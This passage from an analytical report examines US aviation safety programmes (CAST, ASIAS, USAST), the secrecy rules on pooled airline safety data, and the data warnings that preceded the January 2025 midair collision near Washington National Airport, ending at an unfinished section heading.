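CAST's effect is harder to separate from that of better training, because much of what its members agreed to do was training. Turbulence injuries provide a better test than fatal crashes because they happen often enough to produce usable numbers. CAST's turbulence projects began in 2003, and Matthews thought they had reduced accidents. Serious injuries of all kinds on US airlines fell from an average of 35 a year in 1997 to 2002 to 17 in 2004 to 2009. That fits his view, although the first average includes people hurt in crashes, and the average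 for 1990 to 1993 was only 24.

### Other countries improved too

If CAST was the main cause, the United States should have improved faster than countries that had nothing like it. IATA (2008), the international airlines' association, reported that the worldwide accident rate fell 44 percent, from 1.34 to 0.75 per million flights, in the ten years from 1998, which is almost exactly the decade that the FAA uses. The US figure of 83 percent is much larger, but it measures fatality risk, which has fallen faster than the number of accidents.

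Other rich countries are a closer match for the United States. AVweb's *Some Say FAA Safety Goals Achieved* describes a USA Today analysis from about 2006 that found the chance of dying on a domestic airliner had been zero for five years in the United States, Canada, Europe and Japan. In developing countries, the risk had fallen 75 percent over ten years, from one in 500,000 to one in 2 million. The analysis left out two crashes of small US airliners that killed 33 people in total, which made the US record look better than it was. Even so, if other rich countries had reached the same level, the main causes were probably ones they shared with the United States, such as aircraft, equipment and training.

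CAST's work spread to these countries, so they are not a clean comparison group. European regulators and Transport Canada were members by 2007. Matthews reports that China had committed to 27 of CAST's safety enhancements, and that more than 12,000 pilots in the Americas had received its training on approach and landing accidents. CAST may therefore have caused some of the improvement abroad. But it can hardly account for most of a worldwide fall that began decades earlier, especially since its fixes had to spread to other countries and then reach airlines and crews.

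### What the National Academies say about the data

The National Academies have published two reviews of how US aviation finds new hazards, and both are positive about cooperation. One of them, *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024), calls commercial air transport the safest system ever and says that industry led many of the developments behind this, including venues for sharing data. This supports giving industry some of the credit, but that assessment covers several decades and much more than CAST.

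In a briefing on the 2022 review, the National Academies called the work of CAST and ASIAS valuable for managing immediate risks, but found that the two programmes mostly monitor known problems by flagging flights that exceed a set limit. The Academies doubted that the programmes were the best forum for studying hazards that are not yet known or common. They also said that restrictions on who may take part limit the insights the programmes can draw on, and recommended rotating the members' experts and consulting outsiders.

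Secrecy also makes it difficult to check what CAST achieved. The National Academies wrote in 2024 that the sensitivity of aviation data and the lack of public data sets had limited open research on methods of analysis. Outsiders can count accidents, but they cannot easily find out which airlines adopted a given fix, when they did so, and whether their flights then became safer than those of airlines that waited. That comparison would be much better evidence than the national trend, but CAST's members hold the data, and they have the most to gain from a favorable result.

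### The second goal, for 2010 to 2025

After the first ten years, CAST set a new goal. Ken Hylander of Delta Air Lines, then its industry co-chairman, described it in AeroSafety World's *Safety News* (2011) as another 50 percent cut in fatality risk between 2010 and 2025. The FAA does not appear to have published a final result.

The nearest official figure uses another measure, deaths per person on board. The Department of Transportation's *FY 2026 Performance Plan* gives a rate of 0.0 for fiscal year 2024 and a target of 4.4 or below for 2025 and 2026. It prints these as rates per million people, but the correct unit must be per 100 million, since 4.4 per million would allow thousands of deaths a year. The target is older than CAST's second goal. A chart in Stimpson and McCabe (2008), in *Managing Risks in Civil Aviation*, already showed the figures 8.9 and 4.4, so the target is probably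 half of an earlier baseline.

The collision near Washington in January 2025 killed 67 people, 64 of them on the airliner. US airlines carry roughly a billion people a year, so this one accident implies a rate of between 6 and 7 deaths per 100 million people carried, above the target for that fiscal year. The rate the year before was zero, and neither year's figure is a good measure of the underlying risk.

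CAST's own measure has the same weakness over short periods. It averaged 0.6 planeloads of deaths a year from 2000 to 2022. If each planeload were a separate crash with no survivors, the chance of a year without such a crash would be 55 percent at that level of risk and 74 percent at half of it, so one such year would be weak evidence that the risk had halved. Judging the second goal fairly would require CAST's risk estimates for several years around 2010 and around 2025, calculated in the same way.

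A halving would also need to be compared with progress elsewhere. According to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*, the five-year average for the world's airlines is now one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, compared with one per 3.5 million a decade ago. The rate therefore fell by 38 percent.

### How much credit CAST can claim

The best evidence that CAST reduced fatality risk is that the risk fell most for the types of accident it worked on first. Loss of control in flight made up 60 percent of US fatality risk from 1987 to 2000, and controlled flight into terrain another 19 percent. In CAST's figures for 2000 to 2022, no type of accident accounts for more than 35 percent of a much smaller total. The annual risk from loss of control therefore fell by nearly 90 percent, if not more, though CAST has since changed its categories and may now count some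 loss-of-control accidents as system failures.

CAST had also chosen the problems it worked on well. *Aviation Safety*, a 2000 report by the audit agency GAO, found that the FAA's plan for commercial aviation, which CAST was carrying out, covered the problems behind more than three-quarters of fatal accidents from 1988 to 1997. GAO expected the plan to reduce the fatal accident rate.

But the largest risks could also fall the most, and manufacturers and regulators were working on them too. CAST's plan for loss of control included better displays and flight controls in new aircraft designs. Few aircraft flying in 2008 could have had features that CAST first recommended after 2000, so these design changes probably explain little of the early improvement, though changes to training and procedures could have worked faster.

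A rough calculation limits how much of the fall can be credited to CAST. If the 1998 risk is set at 100, the 83 percent fall takes it to 17. The long-run trend alone would have taken it to about 54, and a decline matching IATA's worldwide figure would have taken it to 56. That leaves fewer than 40 of the 83 points for everything particular to the United States in that decade: CAST, the FAA's own rules, and recovery from an unusually deadly few years. The limit is approximate because the calculation mixes different measures and gives CAST no credit for improvements abroad.

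CAST probably made US flying safer. It chose the right accidents to study, and its members carried out well-founded fixes. But it probably accounts for less than half of the 83 percent fall in fatality risk, and the public data do not show how much less.

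## How ASIAS pools airline safety data, and who may see it

CAST began by studying crashes, but by 2007 US airlines were having too few for it to learn much more from them. ASIAS let it also study the records of ordinary flights that landed safely. Airlines already collected much of this data, but the FAA had historically had no access to it. The airlines agreed to pool it under strict conditions about who could see it and how they could use it. Those conditions help explain why ASIAS has so much data and why outsiders know so little about the results.

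### What goes into the pool

The most sensitive data comes from voluntary programmes. Under Flight Operational Quality Assurance, an airline downloads and analyses data its aircraft record on routine flights, such as speed, height and control settings. The Aviation Safety Action Program collects voluntary safety reports from airline employees, and air traffic controllers have a similar programme.

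ASIAS also includes records from government and public sources. Its history page lists 22 datasets, including radar tracks, aircraft position broadcasts, weather observations, mechanical fault reports and recordings of radio conversations between pilots and controllers.

Flight data and employee reports have different weaknesses. Aircraft record every flight in the same way, so analysts can calculate how often a problem occurs. If an airline makes 10,000 landings at an airport, and on 40 of them the aircraft is too fast, too high or badly lined up as it nears the runway, the rate of these "unstable approaches" is 4 per 1,000. Employee reports do not give a rate, because nobody knows how many similar events went unreported. If reports double, the hazard may have doubled, or people may have become more willing to report it. But a pilot can explain what the crew was thinking, which flight data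 does not record.

Analysts often need several sources to understand one event. Rosenkrans (2013), in *Sharing the Wealth*, reports an example from Michael Basehore, then the FAA's manager for ASIAS. Radar showed aircraft leaving their assigned departure routes. Without the radio recordings, analysts could not tell whether a pilot had made a mistake or a controller had approved a shortcut.

According to the Inspector General's 2013 audit, *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress*, ASIAS had 11 member airlines when MITRE took it over in 2007 and 44 by 2013. Those 44 accounted for 95 percent of US airline operations. The pool held more than 136,000 employee reports and data from over 9 million flights.

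The 95 percent figure overstates the coverage, because an airline counted as a member even if it supplied only employee reports. Only 24 of the 44 members supplied flight data, which covered about 41 percent of operations. MITRE considered this enough to show national trends, but the pool had no flight data on some aircraft types that made between 100,000 and 360,000 flights a year. The auditors' examples are all small propeller aircraft of the kind regional airlines fly. Participating airlines also had gaps in their data. One captured only 60 to 75 percent of its data each month because it had too few maintenance staff to download the rest.

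Risk may well be higher where these gaps are, since an airline that cannot afford to collect data may also lack money for other safety work. Congress ordered the audit after a Colgan Air regional airliner crashed in New York State in 2009. Colgan had not fully set up a flight data programme, and the NTSB thought Colgan might have benefited from what other airlines knew about the same type of aircraft.

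By September 2020 the number of member airlines had fallen to 41, but they accounted for 99 percent of operations by the FAA's count. Mergers probably explain some of the drop. ASIAS now has more than 220 operators in all, because it has also admitted private, business and helicopter operators.

### What MITRE does with the data

Airlines remove the names of the crew and the company before they submit anything, and ASIAS removes any names that remain in the text of safety reports. MITRE can then combine the pilot's report, the aircraft's own data and the radar track for a single flight into one account of what happened.

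Members did not agree to join their data flight by flight until 2015, eight years after the launch. Their caution is understandable, because a detailed account of one flight is easier to trace to a crew than a report with the names removed. In 2021 ASIAS completed a study of irregularities in the radio signals that guide aircraft to a runway, and the FAA then issued a safety alert to airlines. ASIAS says the study was possible only with joined data.

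In return, airlines get benchmarks through a password-protected website. An airline can compare its own record with the combined record of similar airlines, but cannot look up a particular competitor. Paul Morell, head of safety at US Airways and the industry co-chair of ASIAS's board in 2013, told Rosenkrans that he might see a problem at one airport and wonder, "am I the only one that has that problem?" Suppose his airline has 4 unstable approaches per 1,000 landings there and 1 per 1,000 elsewhere. If other airlines also have 4 per 1,000 at that airport, the approach route is a more likely cause than his pilots' training.

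An airline has reason not to give its raw data to a competitor or to the FAA, which can fine it. MITRE is neither a competitor nor a regulator, and ASIAS lists the absence of any real or apparent conflict of interest among its reasons for using MITRE. Each company still owns the data it submits, no other member can open that data directly, and a signed agreement with MITRE governs how MITRE stores and uses it. Ownership also gives the companies some power over the programme, since the FAA cannot make them contribute.

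MITRE is not fully independent of the regulator, however, because it manages a research centre that the FAA pays for. It also has little power over the airlines. When their flight data is faulty, MITRE can only ask them to correct it.

*Achieving Global Safety Data Aggregation and Processing* (Mwendwa, 2021), a paper from MITRE itself, says that governments and airlines are reluctant to share flight data even with a trusted third party. It suggests leaving the data with its owners. A central organisation would send each owner a copy of a statistical model, and the owner would train it on the local data and return only the results. The organisation would combine these into a better model and repeat the process. Nobody would have to hand over raw records, but analysts would find it harder to detect bad or unbalanced data because they could not see it.

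### From false alarms to a fix

ASIAS's first study shows how the system handles a hazard. Reports of wrong, unnecessary or overly cautious terrain warnings were increasing in Northern California. False alarms are dangerous because a crew that hears them often may hesitate when a warning is real.

ASIAS finished a directed study of terrain warnings in 2008. A directed study is an in-depth examination of one hazard. At the time, an executive board of government, airline, manufacturer and union representatives approved every study and sent the findings to the relevant safety team, in this case CAST. CAST adopted its first safety enhancements based on ASIAS data in 2009. The analysis of terrain warnings led to three enhancements in all.

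Analysts then used the findings to look for other places in the country with many terrain warnings. ASIAS also developed software that finds these places from radar tracks, and connected it to the program that the FAA's route designers use, so that designers could see the trouble spots before drawing a new route. ASIAS still monitors terrain warnings as a known risk. Its public history lists the fixes but gives no figure for how far the warnings fell.

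Midair collisions took longer. ASIAS began to study the risk in 2008. At Denver, aircraft approaching two parallel runways were setting off collision alarms that tell a crew to climb or descend. In 2022, after ASIAS had supplied analysis to a joint FAA and industry team, the approach to one of the runways moved to an angle of 3 degrees from the runway's line. The geometry is simple:

extra distance between the paths = distance from where the lines meet × tan 3°

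At five nautical miles, this adds about 0.26 nautical miles, or 1,600 feet. ASIAS calls the new approach the culmination of a decade-long effort. That is a long time to leave a collision risk in place after analysts had already located it, and the midair collision near Washington in January 2025 makes such delays harder to excuse.

It is unclear how many fixes came from the pooled data. The Inspector General's auditors found that 5 of the 76 enhancements CAST identified between 2007 and 2013 resulted from confidential ASIAS data. In its reply, the FAA credited ASIAS with helping to produce 16 major safety initiatives. By either count, most of CAST's new fixes came from elsewhere. In 2014, CAST adopted its first enhancements based entirely on ASIAS data, without an accident or incident to prompt them. Three of CAST's enhancements came from studying aircraft that strayed from their departure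 routes.

The route from hazard to fix now has more steps. ASIAS finds possible hazards through tips from the field and by using machine learning to search for patterns. A working group first assesses each hazard, then a second group decides whether to enter it in the Aerospace National Safety Issue Registry. USAST manages this central record of hazards that affect several companies or a whole segment of aviation. Once USAST confirms that a hazard is real, it assigns CAST or another safety team to develop a fix, and the registry tracks the work from then on.

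USAST grew out of the old executive board and, like CAST, has one chair from industry and one from government. The FAA's head selects the government chair. The helicopter industry association VAI (2026) describes USAST as a new team that oversees or supports the existing teams for airlines, private aviation, helicopters and drones.

### The rules on use

ASIAS has six guiding principles. Members may use its information only to find, monitor and reduce hazards that affect the whole aviation system, and never to punish. They contribute voluntarily, their data is anonymous, and they work out their roles together. Uses of the data must be transparent to all members and supporting organisations, though not to the public. USAST is responsible for protecting the members' trust and the quality of the analyses.

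The ban on punishment therefore covers much more than fines. An FAA inspector may not use the confidential data to decide which airline to watch more closely, even if nobody intends to penalise it. According to the Inspector General's 2013 audit and Rosenkrans, access at that time worked like this:

| Who | What they could see |
|---|---|
| Member airlines | Their own data and the combined figures for similar airlines |
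| FAA staff working with CAST or helping to run ASIAS | Confidential data, through about 70 accounts |
| FAA inspectors | Public data, and some studies involving their own airline under strict non-disclosure rules |
| NTSB | Summaries relevant to a particular accident, after a formal request |
| A safety partnership for Latin America and the Caribbean | Quarterly combined figures for US airlines' flights into 22 airports |

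The NTSB's position is the most surprising, because Congress set it up to investigate accidents independently. An agreement of November 2012 allowed it to ask for ASIAS's help after an accident in the United States involving a US airline. In exchange, the NTSB gave ASIAS access to relevant flight recorder data from its archive. A joint working group examined the question at MITRE, and no information left the group until both sides agreed to release it. The ASIAS board, which included airlines and manufacturers, then decided whether the NTSB could publish the material. If the board refused, investigators could still use what they had learned to decide where to look next.

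Rosenkrans gives two hypothetical cases. In the first, a jet runs off the runway after its crew was slow to deploy the spoilers, the wing panels that help an aircraft stop. The NTSB could not use ASIAS data to compare this crew with the industry norm. In the second, ice in the fuel system causes a jet to land short of the runway. The board would probably let the NTSB publish a comparison with other airlines' experience, because the comparison would concern how a system works, not how a crew or company performed.

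This distinction protects the people who supply the data, but it restricts the investigation of human error. Knowing whether a crew's delay was unusual or common across the industry is important for preventing the next accident. If it was common, the remedy is probably better training or equipment for everyone, and the comparison would help the crew's defence.

### The disclosure law and the 2026 order

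ASIAS's principles bind its members by agreement, so they do not prevent a journalist or lawyer from requesting FAA documents under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to federal records. But a separate statute, 49 U.S.C. 40123, allows the FAA to withhold voluntarily provided safety and security information.

The protection applies only after the FAA issues an order under 14 CFR part 193, the regulations that implement the statute. To justify the order, the agency must explain why it expects people to provide the information voluntarily, why disclosure would discourage them, how the information relates to safety or security, how receiving it helps the agency do its job, and why withholding it is consistent with the agency's safety duties. Once the order is in force, the FAA can release the information only as the regulations and the order allow.

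On 1 August 2025 the agency published such a proposal for USAST, FAA's *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025). It invited comments until 2 September. The proposed protection would last indefinitely and cover:

- entries in the issue registry, including who submitted them
- agendas, minutes and presentations from USAST meetings
- preliminary analyses and risk assessments
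- whether a company has carried out a recommended safety enhancement, how it did so and what resulted

Much of this material could become public once USAST had confirmed a hazard and approved the material's release as part of a safety campaign. Industry representatives therefore help decide when the public hears about a hazard. The FAA could also publish anonymised summaries, for instance to explain a rule change. Other agencies and outside organisations would have to agree to protect anything the FAA gave them.

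The FAA excluded from its promise of secrecy any reports involving possible crimes, substance abuse, deliberate falsification, reckless conduct or knowing violations of the rules. These exceptions matter because a company may try to use voluntary disclosure to protect itself, as Southwest Airlines did over its overdue inspections. But the proposal also excluded information that would "generally demonstrate a lack of care, judgment, or responsibility". Read literally, this could include many of the honest mistakes that the FAA wants people to report, so the secrecy of those reports depends on the FAA using the exception sparingly.

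Industry welcomed the proposal. NATA (2025), a trade association for aviation businesses, told the FAA that protecting this information was important because the safety teams rely on companies' proprietary data to develop fixes.

The order became final on 28 October 2026. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* that it covers safety reports, risk assessments, meeting records and information about whether companies have carried out recommended improvements. Protection can last indefinitely, but the exceptions for crime, falsification, recklessness, substance abuse and certain other misconduct remain. The order does not replace other reporting systems, such as the one NASA runs for pilots and others in aviation.

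The protection for information about fixes is the hardest part to defend. CAST closes an enhancement when enough airlines say they have acted, so a passenger, researcher or journalist may want to know which airlines have not. The FAA now has a legal basis to withhold that information permanently. It argues that it needs the information to judge whether the fixes work, and that companies will be reluctant to provide it if the public can see it. The FAA gave no example in its proposal of a company withholding information for this reason.

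### Why the FAA's inspectors cannot see national trends

The FAA also withholds the pooled data from its own inspectors, and the Inspector General has repeatedly objected. In 2009 the FAA promised to give inspectors national trends from employee reports by December 2010. In 2011 it told Congress that it still planned to do so. By the 2013 audit, the date had slipped to December 2015.

The auditors surveyed FAA inspectors and analysts who oversee airlines. Of the 292 respondents who knew about ASIAS, 216 (74 percent) thought that access to national trends would improve their oversight. That figure somewhat overstates the demand. Another 183 respondents did not know about ASIAS, so the 216 were 45 percent of all respondents, and almost half of the people contacted did not reply. It is also worrying that so many people who oversee airlines had never heard of the FAA's main programme for pooling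 airline safety data.

Inspectors said that if ASIAS found a growing problem with one type of aircraft, they could look for it at airlines that flew that type. Officials at the headquarters office that would write the instructions for such inspections said they could not identify new national trends without ASIAS data. ASIAS's managers, who worked for the same agency, answered that they could not give the office direct access because the data were confidential.

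The FAA accepted all four of the Inspector General's recommendations. It had begun sending inspectors a summary of CAST's main risks and fixes in June 2013, and it promised to identify useful trends from the combined data by September 2014. But inspectors still could not see national trends when the Inspector General published a follow-up audit in March 2021, and the FAA again agreed to act.

The 2021 audit also found that the FAA had no robust process for prioritising requests for analysis. This is a serious weakness because the programme has data on 99 percent of airline operations, and that data contains far more possible hazards than analysts can study. A hazard may go unexamined because nobody has ranked it against the others.

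The FAA's work on using ASIAS to identify risks before an accident or incident has also fallen behind schedule. In 2013 the agency planned to develop this ability in stages through 2018, but by 2021 it did not expect to integrate it fully until 2025. According to its history, ASIAS started to develop and introduce a modernised system in 2025.

### Whether the secrecy is worth it

There is a good case for keeping the raw data secret. The FAA cannot require airlines to run these voluntary programmes or to share what they collect, so it might get much less data without confidentiality. Pilots might stop filing reports if they feared that a newspaper would get them, just as they might if they feared punishment. ASIAS's growth under these rules is consistent with this argument, but it does not show how much secrecy was necessary, because nobody has run a similar, more open programme to compare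 it with.

The defence is weaker for national trends, which contain no names. By 2013 ASIAS was sending combined figures every quarter to the safety partnership for Latin America and the Caribbean, so it had a way to share trends without exposing an airline. The likely difference is that the partnership does not inspect US airlines. An American inspector who learns of a national problem may examine an airline more closely, and the airline may see this as a drawback of sharing its data. If only two or three airlines fly a certain type of aircraft, a combined figure for that type can also reveal more about each airline than it appears to.

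These are reasons to withhold some figures, but they hardly justify keeping inspectors from national trends for more than a decade. The FAA told the auditors that inspectors could already see the voluntary reports at their own airlines, but the auditors found that only some airlines allowed this. Those airlines continued to report even though their inspectors could see more sensitive information than a national average, which suggests that access does not always destroy trust.

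The public has the least access and the fewest ways to find out whether the system works. The strongest argument for keeping companies' progress secret is that, after a crash, lawyers could use a record showing that the airline had declined to adopt a fix. Airlines might respond by agreeing to fewer fixes. But passengers could also use that record to see which companies had left a known risk in place, and the prospect of its release would give slow companies a reason to act. The FAA could at least publish the share of flights that each fix covers. The exception for combined figures permits this, and the FAA would not have to name any airline.

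## The 2025 Washington midair collision: warnings in the data that were not acted on

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 64 people on the jet and all three on the helicopter died. It was the deadliest US air accident since 2001. PSA Airlines, which was flying the jet for American Airlines, belonged to ASIAS. The FAA already had years of records of helicopters and airplanes passing close to each other near the airport.

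### The collision and its probable cause

The helicopter was flying south along the river on Route 4, which the FAA had charted for helicopters. The jet was coming in from the south when the controller asked its crew to land on runway 33 instead of runway 1. The approach to runway 33 crosses Route 4, where helicopters were supposed to stay at or below 200 feet. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told a Senate committee in February 2026, in her testimony *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, that a helicopter at that height over the eastern bank would pass only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal glide path. Farther out over the river, the gap was even smaller. The two aircraft met at about 278 feet, so the helicopter was nearly 80 feet too high.

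Controllers relied heavily on "visual separation", in which a pilot who reports seeing another aircraft takes responsibility for avoiding it. The helicopter's instructor pilot reported seeing the jet about two minutes before the collision and again about 20 seconds before, and the controller approved visual separation both times. But five airplanes were approaching from the south in the dark, and the crew may have been watching the wrong one. Poor radio reception had kept them from hearing that the jet was circling to another runway. When the controller told them to pass behind the jet, a keyed microphone in the helicopter blocked part of the instruction. One controller was handling both airplanes and helicopters, up to 12 aircraft at once, although the tower had enough staff on duty to split the job.

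The NTSB determined the probable cause in January 2026, and most of it concerns the FAA. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, the FAA had placed a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path and had failed to review its routes and data regularly or act on recommendations to reduce the risk. The air traffic system also relied too much on visual separation to keep traffic moving. The NTSB also found that the helicopter crew did not keep clear of the jet, the tower team had too much to do, and the Army had not made its pilots aware of how far off their altimeters could be. It listed the failure of the FAA, aircraft operators and others to share and analyse safety data as a contributing factor.

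### What the data showed beforehand

Homendy announced the best-known figure in March 2025. As FlightGlobal reported, investigators had found 15,214 "close-proximity events" between commercial aircraft and helicopters near the airport from October 2021 to December 2024. In each one, the two aircraft came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. Spread over 39 months, that is:

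15,214 ÷ 39 = 390 encounters a month

In 85 of these encounters, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. That is about one serious encounter every two weeks.

Homendy said at the time that the data came from a voluntary reporting system, but this appears to have been a mistake. In later testimony, she gave the same monthly figure, for the same period and distances, and attributed it to the FAA's Aviation Risk Identification and Assessment (ARIA) system. ARIA automatically identifies risky events from data such as aircraft positions, so nobody had to file a report. The FAA's promises to protect voluntary reports therefore cannot explain why it made so little use of its own tracking data.

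Pilots also filed reports. An ASIAS review of voluntary reports from February 2020 to October 2024 found 85 that described close calls between helicopters and airplanes near the airport, or about 18 a year. The total of 85 matches the number of serious encounters in the tracking data only by coincidence. The pilots' reports cover a longer period, and they depend on a pilot noticing the other aircraft and deciding to report it.

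Other records pointed the same way:

| Source | What it recorded near the airport | Period | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA | Airplane and helicopter within 1 nautical mile and 400 feet | October 2021 – December 2024 | 15,214 |
| ARIA | Airplane and helicopter within 1,500 feet and 200 feet | October 2021 – December 2024 | 85 |
| Pilots' voluntary reports, reviewed by ASIAS | Close calls between helicopters and airplanes | February 2020 – October 2024 | 85 |
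| FAA radar-based records | Helicopters on Routes 1 or 4 within 500 feet of an airplane | January 2018 – February 2025 | 348 |
| Ground receivers | Cockpit alarms telling a crew to climb or descend, from any cause | April 2023 – March 2025 | About 15 a month |

The 15,214 encounters show how often safety depended on one pilot seeing another aircraft. A senior FAA air traffic official later cited this dependence as an example of a risk that the agency had missed. The figure is not a count of near-collisions, because a nautical mile is a generous limit, and in many of these encounters a helicopter pilot was probably watching the airplane and keeping clear of it, as the rules allowed. Any helicopter route beneath a busy approach will produce many such encounters.

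The cockpit alarms are harder to dismiss. The NTSB's early analysis found that helicopters set off at least one alarm a month. In more than half of these cases the helicopter may have been above its altitude limit, and two-thirds of them happened at night. The collision also happened at night, with the helicopter above its limit.

### Why nobody acted on it

ASIAS had been studying midair collisions since 2008 and could have looked at the tracking data and the alarms from ground receivers, but it did not actively monitor either. The most likely explanation is that nobody had chosen helicopters near Washington as a subject for study. The FAA prioritised requests for analysis poorly, as the Inspector General had pointed out in 2021, and this would have made such an omission more likely.

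PSA reviewed its own pilots' reports and alarm data from ASIAS, but it could not see ARIA or the FAA's radar-based records. It often reviewed alarms several months after they occurred. The airline had to rely on the FAA or a confidential information-sharing programme to find out which aircraft had set off an alarm. Investigators interviewed four PSA pilots based at the airport, and two did not know the helicopter routes existed.

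The Department of Defense had a seat in CAST, but the Army took no part in ASIAS, so its helicopter data was not in the pool. The Army also did not ask the FAA for data and had no programme for analysing its helicopters' flight data. Such a programme would probably have shown that helicopters often flew too high on the routes near the airport. Pilots in the brigade filed no operational hazard reports in the year before the collision. Until shortly before the collision, the brigade had one full-time safety manager for five battalions, who could spend only half their time on flight safety. Three Army pilots told investigators they had assumed that staying below the route's published altitude kept them clear of airplanes.

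Helicopter operators often did not know they were causing alarms. If a helicopter lacks the equipment, the alarm sounds only in the airplane's cockpit, and the helicopter pilot may never learn of it. When one operator found out that its helicopters had been involved, it changed its procedures. This is only one case, but it is good evidence that telling the other party can reduce a risk with little effort.

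The FAA's Air Traffic Organization, which runs air traffic control, had the widest view of the problem. Its staff reviewed the 874 alerts that ARIA produced for the area between June 2022 and May 2025. They mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and classed none of the events as a near midair collision, even though pilots and controllers were reporting close calls in the same period. A controller who had approved visual separation had normally followed the rules, so a reviewer could find nothing wrong with an encounter that was much too close. The reviewers did not normally look up voluntary reports, and did not involve the aircraft operators.

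Controllers at the airport had identified the hazard without this analysis. In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area, and the tower's controllers formed a working group on helicopters. The group proposed moving or eliminating the part of Route 4 beside the airport, and repeated the proposal in later years. The FAA did not adopt it, and the group's members recalled that higher management did not explain why.

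They also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused because it used that term for hazards on the ground and its chart specification did not include hotspots. Those were poor reasons to withhold a warning about a collision risk, since the agency could have chosen another word or changed the specification.

The FAA's rules required it to review helicopter charts every year, which would have been another chance to catch the problem. It could not produce records of any review of the Washington chart. In 2021, GAO had also urged the FAA to set up a way to exchange information with helicopter operators in the area, but the airport still had no formal process for this when the collision happened.

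The controllers at Washington had identified a hazard and proposed a fix, but they had no system of assigned tasks and deadlines, like CAST's, that required the FAA to respond.

### Capture, conflict of roles or neglect

Regulatory capture is a poor explanation for Route 4. Airlines gained nothing from having helicopters beneath their approach path. The NTSB found that the Army was largely unaware of the danger, and its findings do not describe the Army campaigning to keep the route.

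Regulatory capture is a more plausible explanation for the number of flights. The NTSB counted an unsustainable arrival rate and the airlines' scheduling practices among the contributing factors. Controllers sent some jets to runway 33 to make more room between arrivals. FAA managers resisted staff efforts to reduce the arrival rate. Airlines benefit from a busy schedule, but the investigation's evidence covers the managers' resistance, not any airline pressure behind it.

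The FAA's record on warning equipment also deserves suspicion. Aircraft in busy airspace generally have to broadcast their position through a system called ADS-B Out. ADS-B In lets an aircraft receive other aircraft's positions and show them to the crew. The NTSB estimated from simulations that suitable equipment could have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before it. The jet's crew actually received an alert about 20 seconds before the collision, and it did not indicate where the helicopter was.

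The NTSB has advocated an ADS-B In requirement since 2008. The Air Current reported that the FAA once agreed that such systems help safety but preferred voluntary adoption, partly because a rule could take several years. The FAA later decided that existing requirements were adequate. Cost may have contributed. FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame* reports that Homendy put American Airlines' cost of fitting the equipment at around $50,000 per plane, and that Senator Ted Cruz complained that a few airlines were quietly objecting to the expense. This raises suspicion of regulatory capture but doesn't prove it, because a regulator can reject an expensive rule even if no one lobbies against it.

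A conflict of roles explains the FAA's behaviour better. The agency had drawn the route, directed the traffic on it and decided whether the resulting encounters counted as near-collisions. Moving the route would have meant accepting that its own design was unsafe, and reducing arrivals would have meant handling less traffic. An airline that dismissed its own pilots' warnings in this way would have had to answer to FAA inspectors. The FAA's Air Traffic Organization has an overseer, created in 2004, but that overseer is also part of the FAA.

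The conflict also affected how freely people spoke. Controllers said they felt comfortable filing safety reports, but some other staff feared retaliation. One safety specialist agreed to talk to investigators only after her retirement was final. She said that staff had failed to file mandatory reports on several occasions, and that she had faced harassment for resisting unsafe practices.

There is also a good case that neglect was to blame. The Army did not run the airspace, and it failed too, largely because it had too few safety staff and had not funded the collection of flight data. The FAA's missing chart reviews look like similar neglect. But neglect cannot explain everything, because the FAA considered the hotspot proposal and rejected it. The fairest conclusion is that both agencies neglected the risk, and that the FAA also had reasons of its own not to look harder.

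The collision exposed two weaknesses in the aviation partnership. Airlines, manufacturers and unions are well placed to fix problems they control, but the operator whose aircraft created much of the hazard was not a member. The partnership also relies on the FAA to push members that are slow to act, but it has no equivalent way to push the FAA, and the NTSB can only make recommendations.

### The database, the notices and the FAA's response

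The NTSB made 50 new recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. Two of these directly address the failure to share warnings. In one, the NTSB asked the FAA to define a close encounter objectively and create a public database of where such encounters happen. In the other, it asked the FAA to notify the parties promptly after a near-collision or a cockpit alarm, while the relevant data still exist. The NTSB also asked the Transportation Department's Inspector General to audit data sharing at all air traffic control facilities and publish the results.

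Unlike ASIAS, whose data is secret, a public database would let a helicopter company, a local newspaper or a university see that encounters were accumulating at one airport and ask why. The FAA could build much of it from tracking data, without publishing pilots' confidential reports. The main danger is that people would read every encounter as a near-disaster, as many probably did with the 15,214. A good definition of an encounter would make this less likely and let analysts compare airports reliably, which they cannot do now.

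The FAA has accepted much of the criticism. Its head, Bryan Bedford, told senators in May 2026 that the agency had the data and failed to act on it (*FAA Response to the NTSB Final Report on the DCA Accident*). By then he had set up a new office, reporting directly to him, to run a single safety management system for the whole FAA. The agency removed the dangerous part of Route 4 from its charts in March 2025. In March 2026 it suspended visual separation between helicopters and airplanes in the airspace around busy airports nationwide, so controllers there must now use radar to keep them a set distance apart.

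The FAA's quick response after the collision makes its earlier inaction look worse. The agency says it began using AI tools in February 2025, less than a month after the collision, to find other places with heavy mixed traffic. One was near Los Angeles, where aircraft circling Van Nuys Airport were setting off alarms in airplanes landing at Burbank. The FAA lowered the Van Nuys traffic pattern by 200 feet, and preliminary data showed fewer alarms. Because the search began so soon, a lack of data or technical skill was probably not the main obstacle to acting before the collision.

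The FAA has made slower progress on sharing data with others. Homendy told senators in February 2026 that the FAA had begun to evaluate its data but still had no simple definition of a close call. In its replies to the NTSB, published that May, the FAA said it was creating new ways to share data on near midair collisions. The Air Current found many of the replies vague. The FAA expected to fully address more than half of the recommendations by the end of 2027. The Inspector General planned to start the audit by September 2026.

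In September the NTSB classed 11 of the FAA's 33 responses as unacceptable, including the one on ADS-B In, AVweb reported. *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA* (Ryan, 2026) describes a National Academies report that called for stronger safety oversight and a full assessment of how much traffic the airport can handle.

### What Congress has done

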